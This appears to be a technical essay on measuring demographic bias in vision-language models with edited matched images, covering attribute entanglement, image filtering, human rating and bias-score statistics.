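Compositing can keep everything outside the mask identical in every version of a scene, but inside the mask the generator has to draw a complete face or body from a short prompt. "A photo of a woman" doesn't specify her age, expression, make-up, hair, build, clothes or attractiveness, so the generator fills these in based on the captioned pictures it was trained on. If pictures captioned "woman" show make-up and smiles more often than pictures captioned "man", swapping the two words also changes how likely make-up and a smile are, an effect researchers call attribute entanglement.

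An unrequested change is a difference inside the mask that the researcher did not intend. Whether a difference counts as one depends on which cues the researcher chose to change. For example, longer hair is an error in a test of faces, but it may be an intended cue in a test of how models treat women with a typical appearance.

### When the uniform changes too

Suppose a source image shows a man in a helmet and a heavy protective coat beside a fire engine. The researcher masks his whole body, repaints it as "a male firefighter" and "a female firefighter", and asks a VLM whether each person is a firefighter, a paramedic or a security guard. The repainting changes the uniform as well as the face, so the man might get a helmet and coat again while the woman gets a navy shirt with a badge. If the VLM labels her a paramedic, it may be biased against female firefighters, or it may be responding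 to the less typical uniform.

Suppose the VLM recognises 95% of firefighters in full gear and 70% of those in a plain shirt, whatever their gender. If the generator draws full gear for 90% of the men but only 60% of the women, the VLM recognises 92.5% of the men and 85% of the women. The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from the generator. The same problem could have affected the results for chefs and pilots in Lui and colleagues' test, which also masked the whole person. Specifying "helmet and protective coat" in both prompts would help, but the generator could still draw a cleaner coat or a looser fit for one group.

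### How much one word brings with it

Entanglement is hard to measure with race, because a request to change race calls for visible differences and there is no agreed limit on them. Sexual orientation has no reliable visible sign, so consistent differences between "gay" and "straight" versions of the same faces must come from the generator's associations. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make 1,002 AI-generated faces look, for example, "Hispanic and gay" or "Hispanic and straight". Classifiers trained to tell the gay and straight versions apart were right 83% to 88% of the time, but did no better than chance at separating two random halves of the gay versions or of the straight ones.

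Part of the difference was expression. In a small sample of the OpenAI model's images, the two versions differed in how wide and how open the mouth was. A classifier still reached 72% accuracy when the researchers kept only the middle 60% of images by mouth openness. Cropping the images to the face left accuracy at 85%, so backgrounds did not explain the difference. A classifier relied most on skin and hair. Hair accounted for about 49% of the weight for faces that looked female and 22% to 27% for those that looked male.

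These additions also affected later answers. Datta and colleagues showed the edited images to VLMs, without mentioning the edits, and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Sketches of the gay versions more often mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre, while sketches of the straight versions more often mentioned sports such as soccer. A VLM that infers a career in fashion from a hairstyle must have stereotypes of its own. But the size of the difference also depends on how stereotyped the generator's edits were, and a bias test would count all of it as the VLM's bias.

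### Occupations that change skin tone and gender

Entanglement can also mean that asking for an occupation changes a person's apparent group, which matters because a prompt such as "a Black firefighter" names both. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested how far requests about a person's role or situation change their apparent race and gender. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. Three instruction editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Edit, applied 20 requests to each portrait. Half of the requests named a role, such as senior executive, cleaner or fashion model, and the rest concerned situations such as disability, ageing or receiving free meals. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

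Two VLMs, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared all 5,040 edited images with the original portraits. By their scores, skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of the images, depending on the editor. This happened to 72–75% of the Indian and Black portraits, 54% of the East Asian ones and 44% of the White ones. Changes in apparent race were less common, but almost all were in portraits of people who were not White. The table shows the percentage of each group's edits in which the VLMs judged that race had changed or become ambiguous.

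| Editor | White | East Asian | Southeast Asian | Latino | Black | Middle Eastern | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1.3% | 9.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.5% |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 11.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-Edit | 1.7% | 5.4% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 12.1% | 8.8% |

In one example, a request to show a Black woman as a chief executive also lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed the texture of her hair. In another, an Indian man shown as a surgeon got lighter skin and a narrower nose. Seo and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a drift towards a whiter appearance when the request doesn't specify the person's looks. Brighter lighting may explain some of the lighter skin, since executives and fashion models often appear in studio photographs. The study also relied on visual judgements instead of measuring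 colour.

The researchers also had 30 people rate 1,000 images, half from the original experiment and half from a version with added descriptions of the person's appearance. Each participant rated 100 images, and each image received three ratings. The next table compares the participants' average scores with those of the VLMs on the 500 original edits. For edit success, 5 means the editor fully applied the request. For skin tone, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin.

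| Editor | Edit success, VLMs | Edit success, people | Skin tone, VLMs | Skin tone, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

The VLMs rated the edits as more successful than people did, by about half a point to nearly a full point. They also gave scores that indicated more skin lightening. The average shift from the "no change" score of 3 was only about a third as large in the human ratings as in the VLM ratings. The VLMs' instructions stated the race of the person in the source portrait, which may have influenced their scores. The 62–71% figure therefore probably overestimates what people would notice. But the human ratings of skin tone also differed significantly between racial groups, so the disparity does not depend on the VLMs alone. People and VLMs gave similar average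 scores for changes in race.

Another experiment gave the editor 50 sentences about occupations, each with a photograph of a man and one of a woman. FLUX.2-dev produced a person of the stereotypical gender in 84% of cases and Qwen-Edit in 86%. These figures are weak evidence of stereotyping, because 40 of the 50 sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype. For example, an editor that draws a male carpenter for "The carpenter met with the teacher so that he could fix the cabinets" may just be following the word "he".

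The main experiment used no masks and never asked for a different group, so its rates do not apply directly to matched sets. It does suggest a problem for tests that compare occupations. If the prompt "senior executive" tends to lighten skin, a Black executive may come out lighter than a Black cleaner, even with the same source image and settings. A smaller racial gap for executives could then reflect a weaker edit instead of fairer treatment.

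### Changes that depend on the person in the picture

Even simple requests to edit hair or glasses can have different side effects for different people. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors on photographs of celebrities, across about a million images. Each photograph went through four edits in a row, such as adding a bob cut and then changing the hair colour. After every edit, Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded eight features, including hair type, beard, glasses and head position. The researchers counted any unrequested change in these features as an overedit.

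On average, the editors made about 25 overedits per 100 requests. Flux-Dev, which its developers optimised for generating images, made 64 to 68, while the averages for the other five editors ranged from about 14 to 28. These overedits often followed common combinations of features. For example, several editors straightened the hair or turned it brown when they added a bob cut, and several added a handlebar moustache along with long sideburns.

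The editors made more of these changes to photographs of men and older people. The table shows overedits per 100 hair requests on CelebA, one of the study's two photograph collections. CelebA labels people only as "young" or "old".

| Editor | Men | Women | Old | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 18.0 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 13.4 |
| Bagel-Edit | 23.5 | 14.4 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| Kontext-Pro | 25.5 | 14.7 | 24.8 | 17.8 |
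| Qwen-Edit | 30.4 | 20.4 | 30.0 | 23.2 |
| Flux-Dev | 85.0 | 51.6 | 78.8 | 62.3 |

In the other collection, which also has labels for skin tone, dark-skinned men usually had the most overedits. Editors other than Flux-Dev made 32 to 50 overedits per 100 hair requests for these men and 15 to 29 for the next most affected group. Most editors carried out the requested edits about equally well for everyone, so a researcher who checked only whether an edit had worked would have missed this difference.

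Some of the gap may come from the measurement. Two of the eight features are beards and moustaches, so men have more features that can change. Gemini also agreed with human annotators on only about 80% of the features, and it tended to label very short hair as straight or curly when the annotators chose neither. If its label switched between two images of the same haircut, the study would have counted an overedit that never happened. Nair and colleagues did not report the agreement rate for each group, and the dark-skinned men in the study were only 16 celebrities in 95 photographs. Facial hair alone can't easily explain why dark-skinned men had more overedits than light-skinned men, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

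An edit sometimes changes the target attribute itself as a side effect. *Flux-Sculptor* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which an editor called RF-Edit turned a man into a woman when asked to add lipstick or make-up to his portrait. The paper's own editor, also called Flux-Sculptor, added the make-up and left him looking male. An automatic classifier still gave RF-Edit's images high scores for lipstick and make-up and Flux-Sculptor's very low ones, presumably because it had learned to expect make-up on women. When 20 people compared edits from four methods on portraits of men and women, they preferred Flux-Sculptor's in 68% of choices for lipstick and 76% for make-up.

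Bias tests usually require the opposite edit, which changes gender and should leave make-up the same. Jung and colleagues saw the association affect this edit too, when their editor removed women's make-up while making them look like men. Automatic filters can worsen the problem if they reject a successful edit because the person lacks a stereotypical feature.

### Whether a VLM reacts to a change of colour

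An unrequested change distorts a bias test only if the VLM responds to it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tests whether VLMs respond to clothing colour. It uses images of construction workers and nurses whose gender is impossible to tell, and changes only the colour of the worker's hat or the nurse's scrubs.

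The researchers measured the effect inside the VLM Qwen2-VL, which represents an image as a series of vectors, one for each small patch. They compared these with the vectors for male and female words, such as "father" and "sister". For each patch, they took the 20 closest words and scored the balance between male and female. The image's score was the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest association.

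A pink hat reduced the construction workers' male association by roughly half. Pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female association compared with blue scrubs. These shifts were about as large as the differences between occupations. If a generator tends to give women pinker or softer colours, a VLM could respond to the clothing as well as the face.

The colour experiment measured only associations, but a separate experiment gives some reason to think that such associations affect a model's answers. When the researchers removed a gender-related component from the model's representation of 20 nurse images, the share it guessed were female fell from 65% to 30%. They did not test whether pink scrubs alone would change the guess, and clothing may matter less when the face is clearly visible. A cue is also unlikely to matter much when a model nearly always gives the same answer. All four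 VLMs that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested answered "male" for every image when asked to guess the gender of firefighters whose faces and other visible signs of gender were hidden.

### Noise, false gaps and hidden gaps

Unrequested changes that vary randomly distort the result less than those that differ systematically between groups. When every version goes through the same pipeline, the expected measured gap is the real gap plus $d_B-d_W$, the difference between the average side effects of editing on the Black and white versions. If the remaining errors are independent and have variance $s^2$ in each image, the variance of the measured gap over $n$ scenes is $2s^2/n$, ignoring real differences between scenes.

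Suppose random changes in collars, gaze and expression move each score by about 10 points ($s=10$). The standard error of the gap is then about 0.7 points with 400 scenes and about 0.07 with 40,000. Adding scenes reduces the random error but does not reduce $d_B-d_W$.

Suppose a smile adds 6 points to a competence rating, and the generator draws smiles on 70% of the white versions and 40% of the Black ones. The Black versions will score 1.8 points lower on average even if the VLM treats both groups equally. If the smile rates were reversed, they would hide a real gap of 1.8 points against the Black versions. Testing more image pairs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

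Errors that are equally common in every group can also hide a gap. If 20% of the Black versions still look white and 20% of the white versions look Black, a real gap of 10 points will be measured as 6. If the generator draws every firefighter's uniform badly, the VLM may recognise almost nobody as a firefighter, which leaves little room for a difference between groups. A result of no gap is convincing only if the edits clearly changed the target attribute and left the rest of the picture recognisable.

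### Holding the rest of the person constant

A smaller mask is the most direct remedy. If the mask covers only the firefighter's face, the helmet and coat stay the same and compositing can restore their original pixels. Flux-Sculptor offers some evidence that restricting an edit to the relevant region also protects the rest of a face. Its first stage uses a network trained on 1.25 million examples to find the region that a phrase refers to, such as the lips for "lipstick". Adding this step to one editing method raised the similarity between the original and edited faces, as measured by a face recognition network, from 49.2 to 69.0. In Flux-Sculptor's full method, the step raised it from 69.0 to 74.1.

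However, He and colleagues tested edits to individual features, while changing perceived race or gender alters most of the face. A mask around the face still allows the generator to change age, make-up and expression. Datta and colleagues found that a classifier trained on cropped faces was as accurate as those trained on whole images, so in their case such a mask would have left most of the difference in place.

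When the mask has to include clothes, the researcher can give the generator a reference image of the ones to draw. For the firefighter, this could be the same photograph of a helmet and coat for every version. A photograph of an empty uniform is safer than one of someone wearing it, because the generator may also copy the wearer's skin tone or build. Even then, the generator redraws the uniform instead of copying its pixels, so straps and badges can differ between versions.

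If the researcher uses one Black man's photograph as the reference for all the Black versions, the test partly measures how the VLM reacts to that man. Using many reference faces reduces this problem, but the researcher then has to match them for age, expression and attractiveness, which edited images were supposed to make unnecessary.

Pose and expression conditioning gives the generator a map to follow, such as a stick figure for the body or a set of points around the eyes and mouth. Two versions made from the same map should have a similar posture, head angle and smile. Points along the jaw and nose also record the original person's face shape, so including them can prevent the requested change. Leaving them out lets the generator change the face shape more freely, but other features can also change, because a stick figure does not control a person's build and points around the mouth do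 not control make-up, age or skin texture. The 72% accuracy on faces with similar mouth openness suggests that matching one aspect of expression may leave many other differences.

The researcher can also list in the prompt what should stay the same. Seo and colleagues had a VLM describe each person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, and added the description to the edit request. With FLUX.2-dev, they report that this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for White ones. These reductions look too large. The scale starts at 1 and the average without descriptions was 1.62, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. Yet the reported reductions average 0.87 across the seven groups, which are roughly equal in size. Human ratings also showed less unwanted change with the descriptions, which supports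 the direction of the result but not its size.

Descriptions also made the requested edits less successful, by an average of 0.43 points on the five-point scale. This drop could matter more in a bias test, where the requested edit is the change of group. A prompt can't specify both a different perceived race and the person's original skin tone and facial features, so the description has to be limited to things like expression, age, glasses and clothes.

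Listing what to leave out also has limits, because it can remove the obvious additions but miss subtler ones that nobody thought to list. When Datta and colleagues asked for people with and without a criminal record, the first images included mugshot backgrounds and police placards, and a classifier could tell the two sets apart with about 97% accuracy. After they prohibited text, signs and mugshots, the classifier was still 77% accurate on images from Google's model and 86% accurate on images from OpenAI's.

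## Filtering and human checks of the edited images

Suppose a researcher edits 1,000 scenes to show a firefighter as a Black man and as a white man. In some scenes, the Black version will still look white. In others, the generator will swap his helmet for a cap or draw a hand with six fingers. Filtering removes these failures before the VLM is tested. A good filter must confirm that the target attribute changed, that everything else stayed the same and that the image still looks real. Most tools check only some of these conditions. If an edit also changed the firefighter's coat, a realistic image of him as a Black man would pass checks for race and realism but still distort the test.

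### Did the target attribute change?

The simplest check is to run an attribute classifier on each version. Lui and colleagues did this with FairFace and kept a set only if all four versions received the requested label. These labels are coarse. A classifier can label two men Black although one has much lighter skin, so this check would miss a generator that lightens executives' skin but not cleaners'. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, therefore measure skin tone as well as race. They use CIELAB, a colour scale that separates lightness from hue. Lighting also affects the measured colour, but the versions in a matched set should have the same lighting, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing unrelated pictures.

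Classifiers can also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested an attractiveness classifier on generated faces and found error rates of 23% for female faces and 9% for male ones. The rates were 24% for middle-aged faces and 8% for young ones. If a researcher used this classifier to keep only pairs whose two faces were rated equally attractive, the matching would be less reliable for women.

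A question-answering model is more flexible, because the researcher can ask it about race, the helmet or the number of fingers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the race and gender of people in a subset of their edited photographs. Its answers matched the requested race in 97.9% of cases and the requested gender in 100%.

Smaller changes are harder for VLMs, which may answer based on what they expect to see. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five VLMs questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about ordinary pictures and altered ones, including a puma with five legs. The models answered every question about the originals correctly, but only 25.11% of those about the altered pictures. A VLM might similarly report a helmet that the generator left out, because firefighters usually wear one. Seo and colleagues found that VLMs also tend to judge edits more leniently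 than people do.

CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches its prompt. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) kept generated images only if this score was above 0.2. A fixed threshold is a weak check on race, since a picture of a white firefighter can match "a Black firefighter" fairly well because of the uniform and the fire engine. The study therefore also checked that each image matched the contrasting prompt no better than the image made for that prompt did. This comparison is more informative, but neither check would detect changes the prompts don't mention, such as a new collar or a different expression.

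### Did anything else change?

Comparing pixels shows where an edit changed the picture. In Chen and colleagues' photographs, the average difference from the comparison image was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, which is good evidence that the editor mostly changed faces. But a small change elsewhere, such as a new collar, may barely affect the average, and pixel differences don't show whether the changes inside the face were the ones requested.

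Chen and colleagues therefore checked expressions separately. A VLM labelled each face as smiling, neutral or serious, and 12.1% of the versions differed from the most common expression in their scene. The researchers then excluded those versions and repeated one test, which asked whom the model would feel more comfortable approaching. The groups' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94, but their win rates moved by 6.9 percentage points on average. Differences in expression do not explain the overall pattern, then, but they may affect the size of individual gaps. The three labels also do not distinguish a broad grin from a faint smile.

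### Choosing the best of 30 candidates

The most detailed filter for inpainted people comes from *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, the 2024 study that trained image classifiers on inpainted COCO photographs. Hirota and colleagues made 30 candidates for each gender in each photograph, ten at each of three guidance scales. They then scored every candidate $x$ against its prompt $t$ and the source image $x_0$:

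$$s_{\text{prompt}} = \phi(x)\cdot\psi(t), \qquad s_{\text{object}} = \mathrm{F1}\left[\eta(x), \eta(x_0)\right], \qquad s_{\text{colour}} = \frac{1}{\lVert x_{\downarrow} - x_{0\downarrow} \rVert_F}.$$

The prompt score is the CLIP similarity between image and text. The object score compares the objects that a detector, $\eta$, finds in the two images. If the source contains a person, a tie and a dog, and the candidate a person, a dog and a handbag, they share two of three objects, so the score is 2/3. For the colour score, the program shrinks both images to 14 by 14 pixels and measures how far apart they are, which captures broad areas of colour but not details.

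The program ranks the 30 candidates on each score and keeps the one with the lowest sum of ranks. A candidate ranked 6th, 4th and 3rd, with a sum of 13, beats one ranked 1st, 12th and 5th, with a sum of 18. Every photograph keeps one image per gender, so the filter does not remove difficult scenes. However, even the best of 30 candidates may be poor. The program also chooses the images of the man and the woman separately, so they can come from different guidance scales.

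In a test of race with a white source person, the colour score would favour the Black candidate with the lightest skin. Hirota and colleagues left the score out when they changed skin tone, but this also removed their check on clothing colour. A researcher could instead calculate the score on the clothes alone.

To test the filters, crowdworkers examined the images that each combination of filters selected for 300 photographs. They said whether the clothing and held objects differed significantly from the original, and then whether the colours did. They also matched each person's skin to one of the ten tones on the Monk scale, and filled the gap in sentences such as "A ___ with a dog" with a word for a woman or a man. The table shows the share of images that matched the original or, for gender, the request.

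| Filter | Clothing and objects | Their colours | Skin tone | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Prompt only | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Object only | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Colour only | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Prompt and colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

Filtering did much to preserve clothing and objects. The generator usually got the gender right without any filter, so a check of gender alone would have passed images in which nearly everything else about the person had changed. Even with all three filters, 43% of the images had significant differences in clothing or objects. The colour filter alone did almost as well as all three together, and it preserved objects better than the object filter did.

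The skin tone results are hard to interpret because two people can choose neighbouring shades for the same photograph. Having workers rate some unedited photographs twice would show how much agreement to expect. All these ratings also compare an edited image with its source, but a bias test depends on how the edited versions differ from each other.

Training on the filtered images instead of the original photographs reduced bias. One measure of bias is leakage, which is how much more a classifier's predicted objects reveal about a person's gender than the true objects do. Leakage fell from 13.4 to 7.5 for the ResNet-50 network and from 18.2 to 8.2 for ConvNeXt-B. In the skin tone experiment, it fell from 3.2 to 2.3 for ResNet-50 and from 7.2 to 5.9 for ConvNeXt-B.

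But these results combine the effects of inpainting and filtering. Hirota and colleagues compared the filters only by the quality of the captions that a model wrote after training on the chosen images. The quality score was 75.3 with all three filters and 74.6 with none, and it uses CLIP, which also helped choose the images. Training on randomly chosen candidates and measuring leakage again would show how much of the reduction in bias came from the filters.

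Images that pass the filter still carry traces of the generator, so every version still needs editing. Inpainting a random body part in each test photograph lowered the ratio of "man" to "woman" predictions from 3.7 to 1.5 for a ResNet-50 trained on the mixture of originals and edits, but only from 1.9 to 1.8 for one trained on inpainted people alone.

### Human filtering in CelebA-CF and LFW-CF

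Jung and colleagues had people filter the edited faces in their two datasets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Each pair consists of a real photograph and a version edited to change the person's apparent sex. Five annotators marked every pair as correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept only those with at least three "correct" votes, which excluded most pairs.

| | CelebA-CF | LFW-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 720 | 632 |
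| Pairs kept | 230 | 144 |
| Rejected when the original was a woman | 57% | 70% |
| Rejected when the original was a man | 80% | 69% |

The LFW-CF rejection rates do not match the totals, because keeping 144 of 632 pairs means rejecting 77%. The CelebA-CF rates do match, and since the researchers started with equal numbers of men and women, roughly 155 of the remaining originals show women and 72 show men.

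Each pair still contains one man and one woman, but this imbalance matters because only one of them is an edited picture. Suppose editing lowers or raises a model's score by $e$. If a share $p$ of the originals are women, the average male-minus-female gap changes by

$$p\,e - (1-p)\,e = (2p-1)\,e.$$

With equal numbers the effect cancels, but with the CelebA-CF numbers about 37% of it remains. Jung and colleagues counted how often a prediction changed in either direction, so this error does not affect their measure. It would affect a comparison of average scores on the dataset. Adding a same-group edit of each original would solve the problem.

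A second panel of five annotators checked the remaining pairs. They judged that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6% of LFW-CF pairs. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiling stayed the same in 96.0% of CelebA-CF pairs and 93.8% of LFW-CF pairs. These results are good, but they cover a narrow set of traits that excludes age and attractiveness. The filter was also designed to accept pairs in which make-up had changed along with sex.

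CelebA-CF also inherits associations from the original photographs. The researchers report a skewness of 0.80 between sex and hair length, 0.91 for bangs and 0.97 for wearing a hat, compared with 0.34 for smiling. Hair length stays roughly the same within a pair, so it does not directly create a gap. But if most of the originals show women with long hair, the dataset mainly tests how a classifier treats men and women with long hair, and the result may not apply to people with short hair.

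### How filtering changes the sample

A filter that keeps a set of images only if a classifier recognises every version becomes stricter as the set grows. If the classifier recognises each version 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the filter keeps 66% of sets with four versions but only 28% of sets with twelve. If the classifier recognises one group less reliably than the others, that group's images largely determine which scenes remain.

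The images that pass filtering also tend to be the easiest. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built a test from generated pictures of birds with one unusual feature, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak. They kept only the 33 of 200 species for which a classifier was right about every trial picture. For each combination of bird and feature, they then generated 500 images and kept the 50 for which a question-answering model gave the highest confidence that the feature was present. This filtering strengthens their conclusion, because even in such clear pictures the best CLIP-type model identified the new feature only 46.8% of the time.

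In a bias test, the same kind of filter could make the gap larger or smaller. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 scenes, each with one version showing a Black person and one showing a white person, and people recognise the intended race in every image. An automatic classifier is less reliable when the Black person looks less like the stereotype.

| Black version | Scenes | VLM's rating gap | Share accepted | Scenes kept |
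|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the stereotype | 500 | 10 points | 90% | 450 |
| Further from the stereotype | 500 | 2 points | 40% | 200 |

The average gap is 6 points before filtering and 7.5 afterwards, although the VLM has not changed. Filtering can also hide bias. If the classifier accepts 90% of clear, well-lit scenes with a 2-point gap and 40% of cluttered ones with a 10-point gap, the average falls from 6 points to 4.5.

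In a test with matched sets, discarding single images is worse than discarding whole sets. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, discards an image if its checking model repeatedly fails to identify the person. That may be reasonable for counting who appears in generated pictures, but in a matched set it could remove the Black version of a dim scene and leave the white one. The two groups would then no longer share the same surroundings.

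Researchers can show selection by reporting rejection rates for each group, occupation and type of scene, as Jung and colleagues did for sex. Equal rates offer some reassurance, but a filter can reject 30% of both groups and still remove different kinds of faces from each. Having people look at a sample of the rejected images also helps, because checks like the second panel's cover only the images that passed. Those checks can find bad edits the filter missed, but not good edits it rejected. If people accept many of the rejected images, researchers can put those back and see whether the gap changes.

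### When the checker shares the tested model's bias

Suppose a VLM mistakes 20% of short-haired Black women for men. If the researcher uses the same VLM to remove pictures with the wrong gender, it will remove the pictures of those women, and the VLM will then seem to make no such mistakes in the test. Filtering with a related model could hide some of these mistakes in the same way.

This overlap occurs in practice. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, kept a scene only if CLIP recognised the gender in all 12 versions, and then tested CLIP among other models. Chen and colleagues checked their labels with GPT-4o and tested GPT-5, which is from the same company. They describe using GPT-4o to check a subset, not to decide which images to discard, so a shared bias would mainly make the reported label accuracy less trustworthy.

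Using a checker from another company may not be enough, since many models learn from similar web images. It is better to test whether the checker and the tested model make mistakes on the same pictures. If each mislabels about 10% of a sample labelled by people, independent errors would overlap on about 1% of the pictures. An overlap of 6% would suggest that they share a weakness, and that the filter is removing some of the cases the test should include.

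Human raters are not directly linked to the tested model, but they can have stereotypes too. A list of features to look for, like the one Jung and colleagues gave their annotators, makes judgements more consistent, but it may lead raters to reject a believable image of a woman with a strong jaw. People are also too slow to check millions of images. A practical compromise is for software to reject obvious failures, such as a missing person, and for people to judge the uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest.

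### What to ask human raters

Asking annotators only whether an edited image looks real would miss unintended changes, such as the firefighter's new coat. Bader and colleagues asked their annotators whether the requested feature was present and whether the bird had changed significantly in other ways, and allowed "somewhat" as an answer. A bias test needs the same two questions, with more detail about the person.

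Raters should check the target attribute by viewing one version at a time and naming the person's apparent race or gender, without knowing which one the researcher requested. They need an "unsure" option, as Hirota and colleagues provided. Before deciding whether to remove the images marked "unsure", the researcher should compare how often raters chose that option for each group.

Other raters can then compare the versions side by side and look for differences in clothing, objects, pose, hair, make-up and lighting. They should compare the Black version with the white version as well as with the source. It also helps to ask which version looks more heavily edited, since artefacts that appear mainly in one group can affect the gap even if most images look real.

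Detecting small differences requires rating each image separately. A rater comparing two images may not think a slightly older face is worth reporting, and the crowdworkers in Hirota and colleagues' study had to put pairs with minor differences in the same category as identical pairs. If raters estimate each person's age, warmth of expression and attractiveness on a scale, the researcher can compare the averages for each group. An average age difference of two years across 400 scenes could reveal a consistent side effect of the editing that nobody would notice in a single pair.

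## Calculating a bias score and checking whether the editing explains it

After filtering, the researcher has matched sets of images and the VLM's answer for each image. Calculating a bias score from these answers takes a few lines of arithmetic. Finding out how much of the score comes from the editing is harder, and the difficulty depends on which score is used.

### Mean differences, spread and win rates

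The simplest score is the average difference within sets. If the VLM gives the white version of scene $i$ a score of $y_{iW}$ and the Black version $y_{iB}$, the gap over $n$ scenes is

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i, \qquad D_i = y_{iW} - y_{iB}.$$

The scores can be ratings, probabilities of answering "yes", or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result shows which group does better and by how much. But gaps in opposite directions can cancel when averaged. In Lui and colleagues' test of occupations, the CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised Indian doctors 12 points more often than Caucasian ones, but Indian chefs 9 points less often. Averaging the two occupations would leave a gap of only 1.5 points, so the gap for each occupation is worth calculating as well.

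Lui and colleagues' own fairness metric avoids this cancellation by measuring spread. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct job title for version $j$ of scene $i$, and each scene has $K$ versions, the metric is

$$F = 1 - \operatorname*{median}_{i}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(p_{ij}-\bar p_i\right)^2}.$$

The metric gives a single number for any number of groups, but it doesn't show which group did worse. The median also hides large disparities that affect fewer than half of the scenes. FLAVA scored 0.983 overall on the hard list of job titles but only 0.728 on doctors, who made up a fifth of the scenes. A model that gives the correct title almost no probability in any version also gets a score close to 1, so the metric needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

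A pairwise win rate comes from asking the model to choose. Chen and colleagues showed VLMs two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which person was likely to have the higher income. For a group $g$, they calculated

$$\operatorname{WinRate}(g) = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the model chose a version from } g}{\text{comparisons that included a version from } g}.$$

They asked about each pair twice, with the order of the images reversed, and kept the comparison only if the model chose the same image both times. This removed 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. The share removed ranged from 9% for a question about education to 35% for one about whom the model would feel more comfortable approaching. The win rates therefore describe only the comparisons in which the model chose an image.

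The formula is also easy to misread, because a pair of two men counts as a win for men whichever one the model picks. With five men and five women per photograph, as in Chen and colleagues' dataset, a model choosing at random would give both men and women a win rate of 64%. Leaving out same-gender pairs brings both rates back to 50%. Chen and colleagues leave them out in their main comparison of men and women, which pairs a man and a woman of the same race.

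Win rates show how consistently a model prefers one group, not how strongly. A VLM that would rate every white version one point higher on a 100-point scale could choose the white version every time, giving a win rate of 100%. A small editing flaw could have the same effect. If the Black versions were always slightly blurrier, the blur might determine every choice while barely changing the ratings. Researchers who report a win rate should therefore also report the mean difference in ratings, if the model can give them.

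### Why a measure of spread counts editing noise as unfairness

Suppose a VLM doesn't react to race at all, but small details of each repainted face randomly shift its probability, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over many scenes, these shifts mostly cancel in a mean difference, but they can't cancel in standard deviations, which are never negative. With four versions per scene and normally distributed noise, the median standard deviation would be about 0.09, so Lui and colleagues' metric would give this fair model a score of 0.91. Adding scenes would make that score more precise but wouldn't correct it.

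The three CLIP models in Lui and colleagues' test scored between 0.835 and 0.884. The team made only one image per group for each scene, so their data can't show how much of the spread came from race and how much from the repainting. All the models were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but a model that is more sensitive to small details of any kind will still look more biased.

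The same problem affects scores that summarise differences between whole groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, considered a model whose true accuracy for group $k$ is $\mu_k$. A test with a limited number of people gives an estimate $Y_k$ with sampling variance $\sigma_k^2$. They showed that the expected variance across $K$ groups is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y)\right] = \operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

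The measured variance is therefore too large, on average, by the mean sampling variance. In simulations, other common summaries, including the difference between the best and worst groups, were also too high.

Confidence intervals don't solve this. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a score many times on random resamples of the data. The intervals for the uncorrected variance never included the true value of zero. Subtracting the average sampling variance gave a correct estimate, but the intervals still missed zero every time because resampling adds its own noise. When they corrected for both kinds of noise, the intervals included zero 99.7% of the time.

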